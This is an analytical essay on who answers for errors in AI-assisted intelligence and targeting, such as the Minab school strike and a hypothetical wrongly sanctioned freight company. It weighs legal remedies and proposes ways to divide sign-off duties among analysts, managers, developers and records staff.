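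Some critics of the finding don't defend the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression, but rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

One difficulty with the charge is that an indiscriminate attack usually means the attackers don't care what they hit, as Opinio Juris pointed out in March, but these missiles struck the building that planners had chosen. The mission's position makes sense if choosing a building without checking what it is shows the same indifference. Whether the planners were indifferent or merely failed to think of the risk depends on what they knew about the age of their data, which the Pentagon has not published.

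Other lawyers take a middle position. Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. An April 2026 article in Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake does not remove responsibility for it, and that a reckless mistake may be criminal.

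AI could move this boundary even if the law stays the same. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* argues that as targeting errors by algorithms become more frequent, it will be harder to call the next one reasonable. Deliberately using a system with known flaws might even imply an indirect intent to hit civilians. On this view, a commander who knows that 10 per cent of a system's targets are wrong can plan better checks, but one who plans none can't claim to have been unaware of the risk. Never asking for the figure shouldn't excuse a commander, but it may under a standard that depends on awareness.

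Just Security considers US military law a more realistic way to hold individuals accountable. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. A court-martial can therefore convict someone for negligence that wouldn't amount to a war crime.

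Article 92 applies to people in uniform, so a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency, or an engineer at the company that built the software, would fall outside it. Prosecutors also have to tie the failure to a particular person, but if the system was at fault, as Just Security suggests, each officer may have done what the job normally involved. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* reported that the military had upgraded its inquiry to a formal investigation that can lead to disciplinary sanctions, but doubted that individuals would face any.

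States also have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security argues that this duty already applied in March, because it does not depend on proof of a violation or on the president acknowledging one. The inquiry need not be public, and the families in Minab can't make the Pentagon show them what it found.

### What an injured person can obtain

A rule can demand a great deal of the person who signs and still offer nothing to the person whom an error harms. The table sets out what each rule, with the law around it, allows an injured person to seek:

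| Rule | What the injured person can seek | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| A match is only a lead (Detroit) | Damages for a wrongful arrest, and changes to police practice through a settlement | The city, and sometimes the officer |
| A person must review each match (EU passenger data) | Access to data, correction, compensation and review by a court | The national authorities |
| Human oversight (EU AI Act, once the duties apply) | An explanation of the system's part in certain decisions, and a complaint to a regulator | The organisation that used the system |
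| Staff remain responsible (US intelligence and defence policies) | Nothing that a court would enforce under the policies themselves | Nobody, though an inspector general may look into a complaint |
| Attackers must verify targets (law of armed conflict) | Reparations, usually through the injured person's own government, or a voluntary payment | The attacking state |

Williams got the most, and it came from the city. US law lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but officers are immune unless they broke clearly established law. A city is liable only for its own policies and customs, so a plaintiff has reason to investigate the department's training and rules as well as the detective's choices. This is partly why the lawsuit could end with new procedures. Williams's claim came from the ban on arrests without probable cause. The police warning that a match was only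 a lead gave him no claim by itself, but it helped to show that the police had known the match was not enough.

Unlike Williams's settlement, the EU court's ruling gives passengers a say in what kind of system may be used. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, which would be hard if the system were opaque. They need not be allowed to see the criteria while the matter is still being handled administratively, but in a lawsuit the judge and normally the passenger can examine them, subject to limits for state security.

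The AI Act lets a person affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for clear reasons. Regulators can also fine organisations that break the rules, but the fines don't go to the victim. Someone who has lost money has to seek compensation under other laws, where the reasons they were given may help by showing which record was wrong.

The rule requiring full reparations is the most demanding, but it is the least likely to help families in Minab. The UN mission called for "full reparations to victims", but its report is not binding and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). US law largely bars suits over combat. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to make voluntary payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but families can't demand them. A court-martial under Article 92 might punish an officer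 without paying anyone.

The freight company is somewhere in between. If the US Treasury froze its assets, the company can ask the Treasury to reconsider and then go to court. It might prove from the shipping papers that the machine parts belonged to another firm. But the statute that lets companies challenge such decisions excludes money damages, so the company could recover its accounts but not the money it lost while they were frozen. The government may also show the judge classified evidence that the company can't see. The company could therefore win without learning that a system had flagged it or which analyst had signed the report.

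## Ways to divide responsibility between analysts, managers and developers

Most of these laws and policies let agencies decide what a signature means and who else must sign. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must all be accountable for AI-assisted targeting, legally and in public debate. Deciding what each of them should be accountable for is harder.

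*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Martin points out that officials can't attend another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they leave the gathering and interpretation of information to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses software to search customs records delegates part of that work again. Because the software can't answer for its share of the work, people have to answer for it.

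British targeting doctrine makes legal and policy advisers responsible for separate questions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still turn a local community against the forces that depend on its help. Each adviser is responsible for their own answer, regardless of the other's. For a machine-generated lead, the developer could similarly be responsible for how well the system works, the manager for whether analysts have time to check its output, and the analyst for whether the evidence supports the report.

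### A signature that lists the checks

The simplest change is to replace "approved" with a statement of what the analyst did. For the freight company, the statement might read: "I opened the eleven customs entries and the company register. I did not compare the shipping papers. The system had already read the customs entries." The sanctions official would then know that nobody had verified the shipments, and that the customs entries did not independently confirm the flag.

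If each statement takes 30 seconds, 50 of them take 25 minutes, which cuts the average time left to review each lead from 9.6 minutes to 9.1. The larger risk is that the statements become routine. An analyst who has written "compared all available records" 200 times may write it again without comparing anything.

Software can test such statements by logging which files the analyst opened. *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (Fischer, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposed this kind of log in connection with PEGASUS, a German government-funded project to help police investigate organised crime. The software would store the analyst's settings, views and actions, including lines of inquiry that led nowhere. Each step would have a time, a digital signature and a hash, which is a short code computed from the data that no longer matches if someone alters the record. A court or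 review board could then replay the investigation.

A replay may give different results if the developer has since updated the model, so the log must also include the model version. The log can show that an analyst had the shipping papers open for four seconds, but not whether the analyst read them.

Detailed logs can also harm people who have nothing to do with the case. In Fischer and colleagues' fictional example, software searching a suspect's phone flags the words "package" and "hospital" in messages to his girlfriend. The messages turn out to be about a delivery and a broken ankle. Deleting them would protect her privacy but would also remove part of the record a board would need to judge the search. Fischer and colleagues conclude that designers have to weigh privacy against accountability in each setting.

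### Labels that stay on the report

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed usually don't accompany the finished document, so its readers don't see them. It proposes that agencies produce a searchable, auditable log of the analysis instead of a report summarising it.

A less drastic solution is to label each claim with its sources, the date of the data, the model version, what the AI did and who checked the result. The label would also carry an identification number from the original report. An official who received three reports with the same number would know they repeated one claim, and the agency could use the number to find everyone who needed a correction.

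The label has to be specific because a note that "AI contributed to this report" will soon apply to almost every report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes CIA deputy director Michael Ellis as saying that "AI co-workers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Readers need to know whether a model sorted the documents, inferred that two companies were linked, or wrote the whole report. Someone can still sign for the release of a report that no human helped write, but the signature shouldn't imply that a person did the analysis.

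Readers may need these details most when a report already seems convincing. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and spread a false sense of understanding by sharing them.

A long label can also make the most important fact hard to find. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, recommended a layered format in which decision-makers get an assessment that a non-specialist can understand, with technical details available to those who want them. For the freight company, the top layer could be a single line: "Based on customs data three months old; shipments not verified."

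Labels fail when someone retypes a claim into a new document or pastes it into a system that doesn't support labels. They may also reveal a secret source. The agency then has to remove details for some readers, but it could still keep the identification number and the date.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict

A second analyst can review the lead without knowing what the first decided, so that the second review is a separate judgment rather than an endorsement of the first. The software hides the first verdict until the second analyst has recorded one, and sends any disagreement to a third person.

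Suppose 100 wrong leads reach the first analyst, who catches 80. If the second analyst works independently and also catches 80 per cent of the remaining 20, four get through. If the second analyst is less careful because a colleague has already approved the lead, and catches 40 per cent, 12 get through.

The second review also produces more mistaken objections. If each analyst independently objects to 5 per cent of correct leads, almost 10 per cent of correct leads will draw at least one objection. That is the reason for sending disagreements to a third person instead of letting either analyst block a report.

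Reviewing every lead twice would double the work, but an agency could limit the second review to leads that the first analyst wants to sign. If 20 analysts each want to sign five leads a day and a review takes ten minutes, the second reviews take about 17 hours, or roughly two analysts' working days. The second reviewer would know that a colleague had approved every lead in the queue. The agency could prevent this by adding some leads that the first analyst had rejected, though reviewing them would take more time.

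Hiding the verdict doesn't help if both analysts work from the same incomplete file. At least one of them needs the shipping papers to catch the error in the freight company's case.

### Central Command's second machine check

After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command turned to software for a further check. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

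A second software check may not provide independent evidence. If it reads the same database entry as the first check, it will repeat any error in that entry, even if it uses a different model. This could happen with Maven, which, according to Defense One (2026), finds potential targets by cross-referencing public information with closed sources, probably including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases.

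Suppose that 7 per cent of the building entries in a database are out of date but contain no internal contradiction. Suppose also that a check against recent outside sources flags 80 per cent of the wrong entries and 5 per cent of the right ones:

| What the second check reads | Wrong entries flagged | Right entries flagged | Chance that an unflagged entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same database only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
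| Recent outside sources for half of the sites | 40% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Recent outside sources for every site | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |

In the first row, agreement between the two checks is no evidence that the entry is right, because they would have agreed whether it was right or wrong. Central Command's extra open-source intelligence should move Maven toward the third row, but how far depends on how many sites have recent public information. Maven's first check already uses some public sources, so the second adds less if it uses only those same sources.

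An agency can test whether the second check is independent of the database by changing some entries in a copy and seeing whether the check detects the changes. An outside source would probably have helped in Minab. Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* cites a Washington Post reporter who said that colourful murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

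In *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November 2026 article for The Washington Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force argues that analysts must know when to question machine recommendations. A flag from a second check gives them a reason to. But an analyst who sees "no anomalies found" may take it as clearance, even if the software had no recent picture of the building. The screen should show which outside sources the software consulted and how old they were.

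Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative database, and Pentagon officials stress that it doesn't remove targets by itself. If an analyst takes the school off one target list but nobody changes the database, the next planner will find the old entry again, so someone has to be responsible for correcting it. Gizmodo cites a New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed this to Central Command. According to that report, investigators were also examining the role of the agency that analyses satellite images. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about its databases, a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of the assigned analysts and did not directly address the flaws.

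### Known errors in the queue

An agency can measure whether its analysts are checking leads by planting errors in them, much as airport security projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If it relies on a disaster to reveal poor checking, it may wait for years. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by the US naval intelligence analyst Edmondson, warns that software that rewards speed can gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely produce an immediate error.

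For intelligence leads, a small team could create a file on a fictional freight company whose customs entries and shipping papers name different firms. The analysts would know that some cases in the queue were fictional, but not which ones. After an analyst decided on a fictional case, the software would reveal that it was fictional and block it from any real report.

Suppose that one lead in 50 is planted and that 20 analysts each review 50 leads a day. Together they will see 400 planted leads in a month of 20 working days. If they catch 320, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, give or take about four percentage points. Each analyst will have seen only 20 planted leads, and catching 16 of those is consistent with a true rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. A manager can therefore use a month's results to judge how the office is doing, but shouldn't use them to decide anyone's promotion.

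The results can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors got through. If the analysts caught 80 per cent of the planted errors and 40 real wrong leads in the same month, there were probably about 50 real wrong leads, and the analysts signed off on about ten. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely because people can only plant the types of error they think of.

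Planting errors would take about 2 per cent of the analysts' time, plus the work of making convincing files. It might also make analysts more vigilant, since those who find a wrong lead on most days have more reason to keep looking. The worst failure would be an invented case ending up in a real report, and the risk grows if the team uses a real company's name.

### A protected right to refuse

An agency can treat refusing to sign a lead as a separate decision from rejecting it as false, since an analyst may think a lead is true but lack the time or documents to vouch for it. The refusal can have its own form and a short reason, such as "no access to the shipping papers". A supervisor who still wants to release the report would have to sign it personally and attach the refusal.

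Without protection, analysts may sign off on leads to avoid trouble. Fischer and colleagues describe a similar problem in police work, where officers follow a system's output even when they disagree with it, mostly because of pressure from superiors and to protect themselves if something goes wrong. A formal right to refuse won't change this if refusals count against an analyst's daily total, or if anyone who refuses a lead that later proves real faces an inquiry alone.

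The agency could send refusals to an office outside the analyst's chain of command and exclude them from performance targets. It would also have to watch for supervisors who pass refused leads to a colleague who signs everything, and for analysts who refuse every difficult lead because refusing is safer than making a judgment. Investigating a random sample of refused leads would reveal both problems and show how many real threats the refusals had delayed.

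### Signatures for developers and managers

An analyst can't answer for a false-positive rate that nobody disclosed or a quota that someone else set. Older US guidance suggests where to divide these duties. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out practices they had developed for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They distinguished development (designing, building and testing a system) from fielding (deploying, monitoring and maintaining it). They also acknowledged that agencies often struggle to turn general principles into concrete actions.

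One concrete step would be to require a signature at each stage. The developer would sign a statement of the system's detection rate and false-positive rate, the data used in the tests, and the conditions in which performance gets worse. Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, but below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, Air Force Times reports. A developer who disclosed only the overall figure would mislead an analyst looking at images taken through cloud.

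Developers can't vouch for everything because they often rely on models, software and training data from other suppliers, as Fischer and colleagues note. The statement should list these and expire when any of them changes. It would meet part of Lima and colleagues' demand that developers be answerable for their systems.

Somebody independent has to test the developer's claims, and the US military has been losing the people who could do this. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon has also cut its independent weapons testing office and stopped publishing the office's reports. It says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing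 reports amid oversight concerns*).

*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a government watchdog's finding that, after workforce cuts, weapon systems reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and other qualities. The finding concerns weapons in general, but workforce cuts could also leave an intelligence system with undocumented shortfalls. The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 study recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis, in which an outside body would check them against minimum standards.

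The manager would sign for the number of leads per analyst, the time available for each, and the analysts' training. Writing these down can expose a problem before anyone makes a mistake. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an analyst with 50 leads a day needs 500 minutes, but an eight-hour day has only 480. The manager would then have to reduce the number of leads, find more staff, or sign a statement that analysts will not check some of them.

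The extra procedures make the shortage worse. Statements for every lead, planted errors and second reviews would together take about 18 per cent of the 20 analysts' time, the equivalent of losing three or four analysts.

Managers are under pressure to go faster. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries mainly use AI targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Brennan notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said AI reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. If the human check still takes ten minutes, it becomes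 the obvious place to save time.

A manager who signs off on the number of leads analysts review each day becomes responsible for that workload. The signature won't achieve this if the form only asks whether analysts have "adequate time", because a manager can agree to that at any workload. A better test is to plant errors in the leads and measure what share of them analysts catch at different workloads. If analysts catch 80 per cent at 50 leads a day and 50 per cent at 100, a manager who chooses 100 has accepted the lower rate and can't later blame every missed error on an analyst's carelessness.

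### One lead with a plain and a divided signature

Suppose three things went wrong with the freight company's lead. The agency's copy of the customs records was three months old and still contained the clerk's mistake. The system's leads had been right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 59 per cent for small companies like this one. And the analyst didn't open the shipping papers, which named the right firm.

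If the sign-off is a plain signature, the report ends with "approved" and the analyst's name. The board can quickly find the skipped check because the shipping papers were in the file. To find the other two faults, it has to ask how old the data was and request separate test results, and it may not think to do so once it has someone to blame.

With a divided signature, the developer signs the test results and the manager signs for the workload. The customs data also need an owner, so a member of the records staff signs the date of the last update and promises to refresh the copy every week. The analyst lists the checks. The board can then compare each statement with what happened:

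| Fault | What the signed record shows | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A promise of weekly updates, and a last update three months ago | The records owner; the manager too, if they knew and kept the system running |
| Poor model | The developer's accuracy figures, with or without the 59 per cent for small companies | The developer, if the figure is missing; the manager, if it was there and they used the system on small companies anyway |
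| Skipped check | "Did not compare the shipping papers", and the number of leads assigned that day | The analyst, if there was time; the manager, if there was not; the official who froze the assets after reading the statement |

More than one person may have to answer for each fault, but for different things. The developer is still responsible for a missing test result if the analyst skipped a check, and stale data doesn't excuse an analyst who left the papers unopened.

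The analyst could still abuse the arrangement by writing "did not compare the shipping papers" on every report and leaving the risk to the reader. To prevent this, the agency could require certain checks for particular uses of a report. A report with unverified shipments might justify another search of the records, but the sanctions office would have to return it for checking before freezing anyone's assets.

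People could also use these divisions to avoid responsibility for problems that fall between their roles. Suppose the records owner updates the agency's copy every week, but a fault stops the new entries from reaching the model. The developer may call this a data problem, while the records owner may call it a software problem. The agency can settle this in advance by making the manager who deployed the system responsible for anything that nobody else has signed for.
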